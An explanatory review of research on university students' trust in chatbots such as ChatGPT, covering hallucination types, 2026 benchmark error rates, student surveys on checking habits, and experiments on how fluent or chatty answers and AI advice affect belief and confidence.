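# Students' trust in ChatGPT, belief in authority, and the uptake of incorrect information in academic work

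## Trust, reliance and the errors chatbots make

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed questions in ordinary prose. OpenAI released it in late 2022, and students quickly took to it and its competitors. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (Shoufan and Esmaeil, 2026) cites a survey across 16 countries in which 86% of students used AI tools. Much of that use is for essays and assignments, and some of the chatbots' answers are wrong. Researchers have therefore tried to find out how far students believe the answers and how many of the errors end up in the work they hand in.

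Suppose a student has to write an essay on the 1918 influenza pandemic and asks a chatbot for background. The answer contains ten statements. Nine are true, including that the pandemic killed tens of millions of people and that its deadliest wave came in the autumn of 1918. The tenth, that people called it the Spanish flu because it began in Spain, is false. Nobody knows for certain where the virus came from, but doctors in the United States recorded cases before Spain had any. The name stuck because Spain, which was neutral in the First World War, let its newspapers report the outbreak while the countries at war censored theirs. The student doesn't know that the tenth statement is false and uses the list to write the essay.

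Trust is the student's expectation that the chatbot's answer is correct. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the student does with the answer, such as adopting, altering or rejecting it. Adopting an incorrect statement is overreliance. Uptake is the appearance of a chatbot's statement, correct or incorrect, in the student's own text. If a chatbot gives a student ten statements, one of them wrong, and the student's essay repeats six, including the wrong one, the uptake is five correct statements and one incorrect one. Verification means checking a statement against something other than the chatbot's own answers, such as a textbook. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure does not count, although some of the 63 senior computer engineering students whom Shoufan and Esmaeil questioned in autumn 2025 said they spotted errors this way.

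Uptake can be high when trust is low, and the reverse is also possible. A student who has little faith in chatbots but a deadline in an hour may paste in all ten statements. Another may believe all ten and use only two, both true. A third may believe the claim about Spain but leave it out because the essay is about hospitals, which is overreliance without uptake.

For this reason, a questionnaire on trust cannot by itself reveal uptake, even with more questions. The questionnaire in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of accuracy indicators for chatbots, also covers how confident people are that they can judge a chatbot's accuracy, how often in the past 30 days they received false or inaccurate responses, and how often they look up further information or review the sources. The student with the Spanish error in the essay could honestly answer "never" to the item on false responses,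 since nobody can report an error they did not notice.

Self-reports of checking can also be unreliable. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a survey of researchers in which 87% claimed always to verify AI-generated citations, yet 42% copied reference entries without checking them. If both percentages cover the same people, at least 29% of them gave both answers. Measuring the uptake of incorrect information requires knowing which statements were false and reading what the student wrote.

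### How a false sentence comes to read like a true one

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that developers train on very large collections of text. The model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The program picks one, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. After the words "people called it the Spanish flu because", it may produce the claim that the flu began in Spain, since that continuation is grammatical, fits the topic and resembles sentences that many people have written. The process does not check the claim against a record of what happened in 1918. On well-covered subjects, the likely continuation is usually right because most of what people have written is right.

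Developers have since built on this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training in which models produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer and learn to recognize their mistakes. Many chatbots can also search the web. Both help, but the model still writes its final answer token by token, and incorrect sentences are as polished as correct ones.

Some students in Shoufan and Esmaeil's survey thought that a model queries an internal database and invents an answer when it finds no entry. Anyone who believes this has a reason to take a detailed answer as a sign that the model found an entry.

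In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), the philosopher P.D. Magnus explains why an expert manner is misleading in a chatbot, although it is of some use in judging people. People who write fluently in the language of a field tend to know something about it, because it is hard to learn to write like a physicist without picking up some physics. Readers can therefore treat that fluency as modest evidence of competence. A chatbot trained on expert prose writes in the same manner whether or not the content is right.

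Magnus argues that a chatbot's performance on one topic is a poor guide to its performance on the next. By contrast, readers can test an ordinary source on topics they know and then give it some trust on less familiar ones, because it would be a coincidence if its reliability ended exactly where their own knowledge does. When Magnus asked ChatGPT 3.5, the version available in 2023, about an obscure thesis in the philosophy of science, its answers were often terrible, though its answers about a related, much-discussed argument could be pretty good.

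### Kinds of error

Researchers use the word hallucination for a fluent statement or reference from a language model that is false or does not exist. The word covers several kinds of error, some of which take much more work to catch than others.

A fabricated reference points to a work that does not exist. In the influenza essay, it might be an article with a believable title, a real historian's name and a real journal. Students notice these errors. Nearly a quarter of the 87 comments about specific problems in Shoufan and Esmaeil's survey concerned incorrect or non-existent sources. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) counts a real work cited with the wrong year or venue as real, but a real title with another work's authors as fabricated, because the citation then identifies something that nobody wrote. Searching for the title often shows whether a reference is real, but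 a failed search does not prove that it is fabricated. Automated lookup in that study agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, in part because it could not distinguish non-existent works from works missing from its sources.

Other references are real and their details are all valid, but the papers do not support what the writer says about them. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), which grades citation errors in student dissertations, calls this content corruption. Current models make this error even when given the papers. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) gave six AI systems a set of papers and examined their claims that one of the papers nearly matched a given research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of 38 such claims. The sample is small and the uncertainty wide (from 38% to 100%), but all the papers were real, so a student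 could have caught these 26 errors only by reading the papers, not by searching for their titles.

A wrong detail is a false date, name or number in an otherwise sound statement, as when an answer puts the deadliest wave of the 1918 influenza pandemic in the spring of 1919. References contain such errors too. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), 75.8% of GPT-5.5's responses gave a reference that the researchers could find, but only 48.1% gave one that was correct in every bibliographic field.

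Misleading omissions may be the hardest errors to catch, because every sentence in the answer can be true. A chatbot might correctly state that Spanish newspapers carried the first widely read reports of the 1918 flu, but not mention that the press elsewhere was censored. A reader would then probably conclude that the disease began in Spain. Someone who checked each line against a good history book would find no mistake, and a study that counts false statements would record none.

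### How reliable chatbots are in late 2026

A chatbot's error rate depends on the model, its version, the topic and the wording of the question, as Magnus points out. No single rate therefore describes chatbots in general, but tests from 2026 give some idea of the range.

The best models rarely get an easy question wrong on any one try. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 elementary prompts in families of four, each made up of a seed question and its close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across the variants and on repeated runs. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the top scorer, at 92.4%. These results are a poor guide to how a chatbot will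 do on a history essay, because the researchers kept only seed questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. But the drop still matters for students, since two classmates who put nearly the same question to the same chatbot may not both get the right answer.

A test of factual recall comes closer to academic work. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses hard questions in law, health, the sciences and the humanities to measure whether a model can recall a fact and whether it declines to answer when it cannot. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, has since removed the questions that had become too easy. On the newer version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at the start of November 2026, at 68%.

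The test also yields a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct:

wrong ÷ (wrong + partial + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. This is the share of wrong answers among the responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals, rather than among all responses. At that rate, a model that got 60 questions out of 100 right would give about 24 wrong answers and 16 partial answers or refusals. The lowest rate on the list at the start of November was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, which would mean one or two wrong answers with the same 60 right. A student's exposure to false statements therefore depends heavily on which chatbot they use, even among chatbots that answer equally many questions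 correctly. The 4% also counts against Magnus's view, formed on the models of 2023, that a chatbot gives no warning when it is guessing, since some models now mostly refuse or answer partially instead of giving a wrong answer.

Models have improved quickly on this test. Its net score runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. In November 2025 the leading models scored slightly above 0, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). A year later Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on the harder version.

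Chatbots still make many errors on specialist questions. *AusClinBench* (2026) tested 28 models on current Australian clinical policy. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 83.9% of 137 questions correctly and the other 16.1% incorrectly. It never declined to answer, so a nursing student relying on it for such questions would have received a wrong answer about one time in six, without a refusal to warn them.

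Longer answers are more likely to contain at least one error. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) gives accuracy ratings for 12,681 claims from 1,448 conversations in which a chatbot argued a position on one of 60 issues. Although 95.7% of the claims were rated accurate, only 1,081 of the conversations, about 75%, were free of inaccurate claims. Just over half of the claims rated inaccurate scored exactly at the cutoff, so outright falsehoods were rarer than these figures suggest. If each of *n* statements is right with probability *r*, independently of the others, then all of them are right with probability *r*ⁿ, which is 64% for ten statements when *r* is 95.7%. The conversations averaged about nine claims and did somewhat better than the formula predicts, perhaps because errors cluster in a few of them. Even a chatbot that is usually accurate can therefore give an answer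 like the one about the Spanish flu, which was mostly right but contained one false statement.

None of these tests measures the error rate for everyday essay questions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes, but cautions that these conversations are much harder than ordinary use.

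### Why rarer errors can make checking seem pointless

Checking takes time, and its benefit depends on how often it finds an error. Suppose it takes two minutes to check a statement, and an error left in the essay loses the student marks worth thirty minutes' work. A check that always catches the error saves three minutes on average if one statement in ten is false, which makes it worthwhile, but only 36 seconds if one in fifty is false, which does not. Experience also discourages checking when errors are rare. A student who checks twenty statements has about a 12% chance of finding nothing wrong if the error rate is 10%. At 1% the chance is 82%, and most students who tried checking would think they had wasted their time.

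This is reasoning about the effort of checking, not a finding about what students do. Magnus expects something similar because comparing sources takes time and attention, and most people already rely on websites without checking them elsewhere. Less checking would not necessarily mean more errors in essays. If 10% of statements are false, and students check half of all statements and catch every error they check, 5% of the statements still get through as errors. If only 1% are false and students check nothing, 1% get through. The students harmed would be those who meet one of the remaining errors and are not in the habit of checking.

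Checking is also hardest on subjects that few people have written about, where students may most want help. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) reports an audit of 20,092 claims from encyclopedia articles written by language models. As the subjects grew more obscure, the share of claims confirmed fell from 94% to 56%. The share found false stayed under 2%, and the rest could not be verified. The paper interprets this as a sign that the models contain knowledge that outside evidence does not cover. That seems generous, since an unverifiable claim may also be wrong, and a student who finds no evidence either way still has to decide whether to use it.

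Whether a student accepts a chatbot's answer or keeps looking depends partly on their epistemic beliefs, which are their beliefs about what knowledge is, where it comes from and what justifies it. A student who believes an authority's word is enough (researchers call this justification by authority) might stop at an answer that sounds expert, while a student who wants several independent sources to agree would keep looking.

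## How far students say they trust ChatGPT

Students may give one answer when a survey asks about chatbots in general and another when it asks about a particular piece of text. Urban, Beranová and colleagues asked about both. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,289 university students about their epistemic beliefs concerning generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text or images, and reported the results at the 2026 meeting of the American Educational Research Association. The students fell into three groups:

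- **Uncritical (40%)**: high trust in generative AI and little verification.
- **Inconsistent (38%)**: sceptical of generative AI in general, but trusting of specific output.
- **Critical (22%)**: low trust and a strong need for verification.

The Uncritical students relied on ChatGPT the most. The researchers work at Czech and Slovak institutions, but their abstract doesn't give the country or date of the survey, so it is unclear which models the students had in mind. In *From Blind Trust to Critical Inquiry*, Rind, Bhatti and Chellappan (2026) study the same link between epistemic beliefs and ChatGPT use through interviews in Oman.

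### How the method forms the groups

The researchers grouped students with similar answers using a statistical method called two-step cluster analysis, so no student chose one of these labels. In the method's most common form, a program first goes through the answers one student at a time. It adds each student to an existing small cluster if their answers are close enough to it, and otherwise starts a new one. This might reduce 1,289 students to a few dozen small clusters. The program then merges the two most similar clusters and repeats this until only one is left.

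It then has to decide where along the way to stop. A common guide is the Bayesian information criterion:

*k* ln(*n*) − 2 ln(*L*)

Here *n* is the number of students, *k* is the number of quantities needed to describe the groups, and *L* measures how well the groups fit the students' answers. Lower scores are better. Every extra group improves the fit but also raises *k*, so it is worth adding only if it lowers the score. Researchers can also set the number of groups themselves. Either way, they name each group based on its average answers.

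The sizes of the groups therefore depend partly on the questions. If Urban and colleagues had asked only about AI in general, the Inconsistent students would have given sceptical answers, much like the Critical ones, and the survey might have found that 60% of students were sceptics. If it had asked only about specific output, the Inconsistent students would have looked like the Uncritical ones, and it might have found that 78% were trusting. These figures are rough, because the program uses all the answers at once, but they show how much the result can change without any student changing their mind.

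The grouping also depends on the method. Cluster analysis can divide students into groups even when their trust varies smoothly from low to high. Students near a boundary could end up in either group, and a different setting might produce two groups or four. In some versions, even the order in which the program reads the students can change the result. For a random sample of this size, the margin of error on the 40% would be about three percentage points, but that covers only chance differences in who took part. The figure does not show that 40% of all students believe whatever ChatGPT writes.

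### Doubting chatbots but believing the answer

The Inconsistent group is the most interesting of the three because these students would already agree with a warning that chatbots make mistakes. One of them might think that ChatGPT often gets history wrong but still believe its false claim that the 1918 pandemic got the name Spanish flu because it began in Spain.

The two beliefs can be consistent, although the label makes them look like a lapse in logic. A student who thinks that one statement in ten is false should still think that any given statement is probably true, and should also expect an answer of ten statements to contain an error. But knowing the error rate doesn't help the student find the error, because nothing about the sentence on Spain distinguishes it from the other nine.

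General scepticism protects students only if it leads them to check statements, or at least to leave out those they can't confirm. Otherwise it may even do some harm, because students who think of themselves as sceptics may feel that they have already taken the risk into account, and their answers wouldn't worry a teacher who asked whether they trusted ChatGPT. A particular answer also has attractions that chatbots in general lack, since it is on the right topic and may supply the sentence a student's paragraph needs.

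This is an argument about why the group could be at risk. Urban and colleagues measured beliefs and did not report how many errors each group adopted.

### Trust depends on the task

Researchers can also ask students how much they trust ChatGPT for particular tasks. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, 77 of them in computer science, and interviewed four. They did not specify which version of ChatGPT the students used. The students' overall trust in ChatGPT averaged about 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Their trust ratings for individual tasks are below, along with each rating's correlation with overall trust (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

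| Task | Average trust (1–5) | Correlation with overall trust |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 3.05 | −0.04 |
| Explaining | 3.02 | 0.14 |
| Coding | 3.01 | 0.09 |
| Editing | 2.94 | 0.06 |
| Gathering information | 2.86 | 0.23 |
| Writing | 2.79 | 0.16 |
| Translating | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Generating ideas | 2.73 | 0.00 |
| Solving problems | 2.52 | 0.24 |
| Entertainment | 2.22 | 0.13 |
| Finding sources | 2.19 | 0.31 |

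Only the correlations for gathering information, solving problems and finding sources were statistically significant.

Bouyzourn and Birch think that students trust ChatGPT most where they can easily verify its output. That makes sense for code. An undergraduate they call Tom trusted it for debugging "because either it gets it right or I still have the bug". Nothing similar alerts a student to a false sentence in a history essay. But the explanation works less well for summarising, the task students trusted ChatGPT with most, because they can check a summary only by reading the original, and many ask for a summary to avoid doing that. Perhaps they trust summaries because the chatbot has been given the text, or because they rarely find out when a summary is wrong.

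These students rated their overall trust slightly higher than their trust for any single task, which seems to be the opposite of what Urban and colleagues found in their Inconsistent group. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the Edinburgh scales had different labels for overall trust ("very low" to "very high") and trust for tasks ("not at all" to "completely"). The students were also rating categories of task, such as "summarising", rather than an actual summary.

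Students trusted ChatGPT least for finding sources, yet their trust in it for this task correlated more strongly with overall trust than their trust in it for any other task. Bouyzourn and Birch see this as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. They suggest that students mistake confident writing for accuracy.

Students' confidence in ChatGPT's references averaged 2.19, which means that most of them did not trust the references much, and that was sensible. Its correlation with overall trust in ChatGPT was a modest 0.31, so differences in one rating account for only about a tenth of the variation in the other. With 115 students, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.14 and 0.47. That range includes the correlations for solving problems and gathering information, so references may have ranked first among the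 tasks by chance. Confidence in references was the strongest correlate of overall trust only among the tasks, although it is described in the paper's abstract as the single strongest. Overall trust had a higher correlation, 0.55, with how expert the students thought ChatGPT was.

A simpler explanation is also possible. Made-up references are among ChatGPT's best-known faults, so a student who trusts it even for references probably trusts it for most things. If so, a question about references would help identify very trusting students, but it would not show that automation bias caused their trust.

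Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week also trusted it more, rating it 3.43 on average compared with 2.85 for the rest. This may be because using it builds trust or because students who trust it use it more. Students who said they understood how language models work trusted it somewhat less than the others (3.06 compared with 3.35), though this difference only just reached statistical significance. Studying computer science made no clear difference.

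The interviews suggest that checking ChatGPT's answers can raise or lower students' trust in it. Tom came to trust ChatGPT more because the answers he verified were "accurate or close enough". Ishaan, a postgraduate in biomedical AI, trusted it to gather information until he looked up its references and found that they did not exist. As chatbots make fewer errors, more students will presumably have Tom's experience than Ishaan's.

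The participants were volunteers, who may be keener on ChatGPT than other students. About two-thirds were frequent users. If only half had been, and each group's average had stayed the same, overall trust would have been 3.14 instead of 3.23, so this imbalance makes little difference. The large share of computer science students is a bigger problem for applying the results to essay writing. The survey found no significant difference between them and other students in how far they trusted ChatGPT to find sources, but it included only 38 students from other fields and could easily have missed one.

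### Students who know about the errors

Students may keep using ChatGPT even when they know it makes things up. For *Uptake of Large Language Models by London Medical Students*, Alazzawi and Lam (2026) interviewed 15 students at two medical schools. All 15 recalled ChatGPT giving them outdated or hallucinated information, and eight had come across references to works that did not exist. Yet all 15 used it to summarise topics, and 13 used it in place of a search engine. Eight felt they depended on it too much.

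These students did adjust what they used ChatGPT for. Nine thought it inadequate for questions about clinical guidelines, and students preferred official sources such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which publishes treatment guidance in England. One had stopped using it to answer questions because they did not want to "be learning the wrong things". Sensible reliance might look like this, with more caution where a mistake would matter more and a better source is easy to find.

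Nine of the students said it was hard to trust ChatGPT on a subject they did not already know, and one explained that "you need to have a bit of an understanding already" to be sure an answer is right. But students often turn to a chatbot because they lack that understanding. The more junior students found errors especially hard to detect.

Alazzawi and Lam recruited through posters and mailing lists, which may have attracted students with a particular interest in AI. These students might be unusually heavy users or unusually alert to errors, so the direction of any bias is unclear. Such bias would affect the proportions reported, but not the finding that students can know about hallucinations and still use ChatGPT.

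*In ChatGPT they trust* (2025) reports interviews with 20 university students in Hong Kong. Most of the students let ChatGPT relieve them of the burdens of learning, which the study counts as misuse. Some of these students knew about hallucination and knew that cross-checking the output would be a new burden, but they kept relying on it.

The study calls this paradoxical and suggests that the students saw ChatGPT as an agent, something that acts on its own, which may encourage emotional trust. That is possible, and the misusers were more inclined to see it that way. But there may be no paradox, because even a student with little trust in a chatbot may decide that checking its answers isn't worth the time. Twenty interviews can't show which explanation is right, and both may apply to the same student.

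Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Teachers’ and students’ use of ChatGPT at Social science faculty*, interviewed 16 students at public and private universities in Bangladesh and write that the students "never doubt the precision of ChatGPT". Taken literally, this would make them the most trusting students in any of these studies.

The interviews quoted in the paper are less clear-cut. One student was not worried about reliability because ChatGPT made life more enjoyable and assignments quick to finish, which sounds more like indifference than trust. Another said that students had to know how to ask to get a "genuine answer", so she evidently knew that some answers were better than others.

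The same paper includes a survey of 384 students, who gave an average of 3.68 out of 5 to the statement that they frequently verify ChatGPT's information. Someone who never doubts an answer has little reason to verify it, but the survey and the interviews used different samples, so the results could both be accurate. However, students know they are supposed to check, and it is easy to agree with a statement on a form. Admitting to an interviewer that they don't worry about accuracy is less flattering, and so perhaps more believable. But the 16 interviewees were chosen because they were available and willing, so their answers can't be generalized to all Bangladeshi students.

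Several things could explain the contrast with London. Medical students learn early that wrong facts can hurt people, and they can check answers against official guidance. The Bangladeshi students were in the social sciences, where mistakes may be harder to pin down, and those surveyed rated their universities poorly on setting clear standards for using ChatGPT. Better technology probably doesn't explain their confidence. Of the students surveyed, 97% used the free version, and one teacher complained that they couldn't afford ChatGPT-4, which suggests that the research began when only paying customers could use that model. If so, these students had more errors to notice than students do now.

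### What students say about checking

Larger polls cover habits more than trust. The polling company Opinium surveyed 1,000 university students in Great Britain in April 2026 for *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), by the Policy Institute at King's College London. Of the 899 who used AI tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, 15% said they always checked the output before using it, 28% usually did, 37% sometimes did, and 19% rarely or never did. Workers gave similar answers, with 44% saying they usually or always checked.

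Some 85% of these students said that AI had given them work or content with at least one problem, but the problems listed included bland writing and the wrong tone as well as false statements. Factual errors were the most common problem, reported by 37%, followed by made-up sources, quotes or statistics, at 31%. Both figures include only errors that students noticed.

Students called the consequences a minor inconvenience or no real problem in 55% of cases, and serious in 9%. Many students have seen AI go wrong and still don't check regularly, perhaps partly because the errors they know about have mostly seemed harmless to them.

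The poll doesn't show how thoroughly students checked. A student who "usually" checks might compare every statement with a textbook or just click on one link. Studies that observe students at work are a better guide to thoroughness. Students also have a reason to exaggerate how often they check, since universities commonly tell them to verify what AI produces. The poll therefore probably overstates the share who check usually or always (43%) and understates the share who check only sometimes or less (56%).

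Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, asked students which sources they used, a question that gives them less reason to flatter themselves. Their poll for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, covered 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the UK in December 2025, and 94% had used AI to help with assessed work. Of the students polled, 37% used AI more than traditional sources such as web pages, textbooks and lecture notes, 34% used traditional sources more, and 29% used both equally. The first group includes 8% who mostly used AI and rarely opened a traditional source. These students are the least likely to come across an error by chance, because they seldom read anything that could contradict the chatbot.

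The same poll suggests that confidence depends on the subject. Overall, 42% of students agreed that content created by AI would get a good grade in their field, but only 25% of those in the arts and humanities did. Grades are an imperfect measure of accuracy, because markers can miss false statements and can mark down an accurate essay for being dull.

### Worry about false results has fallen

In Stephenson and Armstrong's annual survey, the share of students who said that false results or hallucinations made them less likely to use AI for their studies fell from 51% in the 2025 edition to 35% in the 2026 edition. Fewer students also named the risk of being accused of cheating (down from 53% to 42%) or their institution's disapproval (down from 31% to 21%). Part of the fall in worry about false results may therefore reflect students becoming more relaxed about AI in general, but that worry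 fell the most, by 16 percentage points.

Chatbots had improved, and students ought to worry less if chatbots make fewer mistakes, so this isn't necessarily a sign of growing complacency. Whether trust has grown faster than accuracy is a question of calibration, or how closely students' confidence matches how often the answers are right. Measuring that would require comparing students' ratings with the error rates of the chatbots they used, on the questions they asked, and none of these surveys did so. The item also measures trust only indirectly, because a student who expects errors but is no longer deterred by them would not tick the box.

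All of these results are somewhat dated. The undergraduates in this survey answered in December 2025, before most of the past year's improvement on Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall, and the King's poll of April 2026 also came before the models students use now. Students who have since seen fewer errors may well trust chatbots more than these results suggest.

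## How fluent answers raise credibility and confidence

A student who knows little about the 1918 pandemic can't check a chatbot's account of it against what they already know, so they may judge it by how it reads. Style can lead to overreliance in two steps. First, smooth writing or a friendly tone makes the answer seem credible. Second, having an answer that seems credible makes the student surer of themselves, so they write down something they would otherwise have looked up or left out. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately, and often with adults recruited online rather than students.

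### Easy reading and belief

Psychologists call a text fluent when it is easy to read and take in. *Why we believe chatbots* (Jaidka and Cai, 2026) reviews experiments in which fluency made claims more believable. Researchers changed the font or the rhyme and kept the meaning the same. People judged statements more truthful when the font was easy to read, and they rated rhyming aphorisms as more accurate than versions that did not rhyme.

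One explanation is that ease of reading is often a useful clue that a claim is true. Familiar claims are easy to read, and claims that people often repeat are probably true more often than not. But a clear font or a neat phrase produces the same feeling of ease, and readers don't always notice where the feeling comes from. A chatbot phrases false claims, such as that the Spanish flu began in Spain, as clearly as true ones.

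Magnus's argument about expert style concerned a defensible inference, that people who write like historians usually know some history. Fluency may influence readers without any such reasoning. If so, it could also influence students who know that chatbots write smoothly about things they get wrong.

Jaidka and Cai also describe a study of summaries of scientific papers, which are closer to essays than fonts and rhymes are. Readers rated the scientists as more credible and trustworthy when GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT, had written the summaries than when humans had, largely because GPT used simpler language. Simple language also has a benefit, since it helps people understand what they read.

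Readers can believe more of a text without getting worse at telling true statements from false ones. Suppose readers of a clumsy text accept 70% of its true statements and 40% of its false ones, and smoother wording raises both figures by ten points. The readers are now more credulous, but the gap is still 30 points. If the text contains nine true statements and one false one, they accept on average 0.9 more true statements and 0.1 more false ones. Smooth wording would do more harm if it mainly raised belief in the false statements, for example by hiding gaps in an argument that clumsy wording would expose. To separate these possibilities, an experiment has to vary fluency and accuracy independently, so that some readers see true statements in clumsy wording and others see false statements in smooth wording.

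Readers may also learn to distrust polished writing. Jaidka and Cai consider it an open question whether the stock phrases typical of chatbots make a text seem more or less trustworthy.

### A friendly tone

Tone is different from fluency, because a chatbot can explain something equally clearly with or without small talk. In their 2026 journal article *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested the effect of tone in a preregistered online experiment with 477 people. According to a report in the Russian newspaper Век, *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), the participants were American adults aged 18 to 77, so this was not a student sample.

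The researchers told participants that they were testing Aida, a new health assistant that used ChatGPT's technology. Aida actually followed a script that included false health claims, each shown for about eight seconds. Some participants saw a highly conversational version that greeted them, made small talk, referred back to earlier details and displayed its answers letter by letter, as if someone were typing. Others saw a plainer version without these features.

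Participants trusted the conversational version more, and since the script was otherwise the same, the extra trust can't have come from better information. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a Penn State University news release. However, participants had only eight seconds to think about such claims, while a student writing an essay can reread an answer as often as they like.

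Liao and Sundar explain the result by the "negative machine heuristic", a mental shortcut in which people assume that machines, compared with humans, are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. People who apply it to a health chatbot have a reason to discount its advice, since a machine might miss something that a doctor would notice about a patient. Aida's chatty manner made people less inclined to think this way, and they trusted it more as a result. It did not make them see Aida as more accurate or objective, so it seems to have raised their trust only by removing a reason for doubt.

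The effect of tone is better established than this explanation for it. In an earlier conference abstract, Liao and Sundar instead attributed the effect to the "social presence heuristic", in which people respond to a machine as if it were another person. The abstract appears to describe the same experiment, with the same design and number of participants. Both explanations may be partly right, because a chatbot that seems more like a person also seems less like a machine.

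The effect may also be weaker for essays on factual subjects. People who doubt that a machine can make subjective judgements have reason to be wary of its medical advice or its interpretation of a poem, but little reason to distrust the dates it gives for a pandemic.

Labelling a text as AI-written may not make readers more sceptical of it. In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) found that people recognised whether a source was human or AI but did not consistently rate either one higher. A difference appeared only in a post hoc analysis, and only among participants with strong machine heuristics.

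### What a checking button did

Liao and Sundar also tested whether a verification tool would reduce misplaced trust. They divided participants among four versions of the chatbot:

- no verification option
- a cue about verification that participants could not use to check anything
- a button that participants had to click to check the information before they could continue
- a button that they could click or ignore

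The cue alone made almost no difference. Only participants who used a button found the information less credible, and they trusted Aida less as a result. If all of them had chosen to check, they might have been more sceptical to begin with, but participants with the compulsory button had no choice.

Of the 122 people who could choose whether to check, 61 did. An optional button like this can therefore protect only about half of the people who are offered it, and perhaps fewer when they have a deadline.

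The experiment tested verification only on false information. Lower trust was the right response to Aida, but the experiment could not show whether checking also makes people doubt true statements.

### Metacognitive bias

The second step concerns people's confidence in themselves. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, including judging whether one knows enough to answer a question. Metacognitive bias is the gap between how well people think they have done and how well they have actually done:

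bias = estimated score − actual score

Suppose a student answers ten questions about the 1918 pandemic and thinks eight answers are right, but only five are. The student is overconfident, with a bias of +3, or 30 percentage points. A classmate who also gets five right but thinks only four are right is underconfident, with a bias of −1.

A student with a bias of zero can still doubt correct answers and trust incorrect ones. Two students might each get five out of ten and correctly estimate their score at five, yet one doubts the five incorrect answers and the other doubts the five correct ones. The ability to tell one's correct answers from one's incorrect ones is called metacognitive sensitivity. In an essay, a student with too much confidence won't check anything, while one with poor sensitivity will check accurate statements and leave errors unchecked.

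Fluent answers could affect these judgements by making a task feel easy. When people struggle to answer a question, they have a sign that they may not know enough. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes research suggesting that instant, fluent AI answers weaken such signals, especially for novices, and so encourage people to accept an answer without verifying it. For example, a student who learns in three seconds why people called the disease the Spanish flu misses the warning that an hour of failed searching would have given them.

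### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to a chatbot's answer affects whether people answer a question at all. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The participants were not specifically students.

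Everyone received the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some participants had access to advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that usually got these questions wrong. In Study 1a they could put the questions to the model themselves. From Study 1b onwards, the advice was one of three saved model answers to each question, picked at random. Participants chose whether to see the advice until Study 4, when it appeared automatically.

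The table gives the results when participants had no money riding on their answers. Blank and nonsensical responses count as "I don't know".

| Study | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |

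"I don't know" answers fell most in Study 1b, from 44% to 3%. In Study 2, people without AI gave this answer less often, perhaps because the researchers also asked them how confident they were and this encouraged them to guess. But access to AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers in every study. Across Studies 2 to 4, correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%.

The share of correct answers fell by about 18 percentage points with the AI advice. It would have stayed the same if the advice had only replaced "I don't know" with wrong answers, so many people must have given up an answer they knew or could have guessed. Marcoccia and colleagues find this striking because people usually give advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way from their own view towards an adviser's.

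Study 2 also allows an estimate of metacognitive bias, the gap between confidence and accuracy. Without AI or payments, participants' average confidence was 29.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, and they got 27.6% of the questions right. If the scale is read as a percentage chance of being right, their bias was only about +2 points. With AI, confidence was 75.9 and accuracy was 10.0%, a bias of about +66 points. The comparison is rough, partly because it isn't clear what confidence in an "I don't know" answer means.

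### Paying people to be right

In Studies 2 to 4, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for saying "I don't know". If *p* is the probability that an answer is right, the expected payment in cents is

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 10(2*p* − 1)

so it pays to answer only when *p* is above one half.

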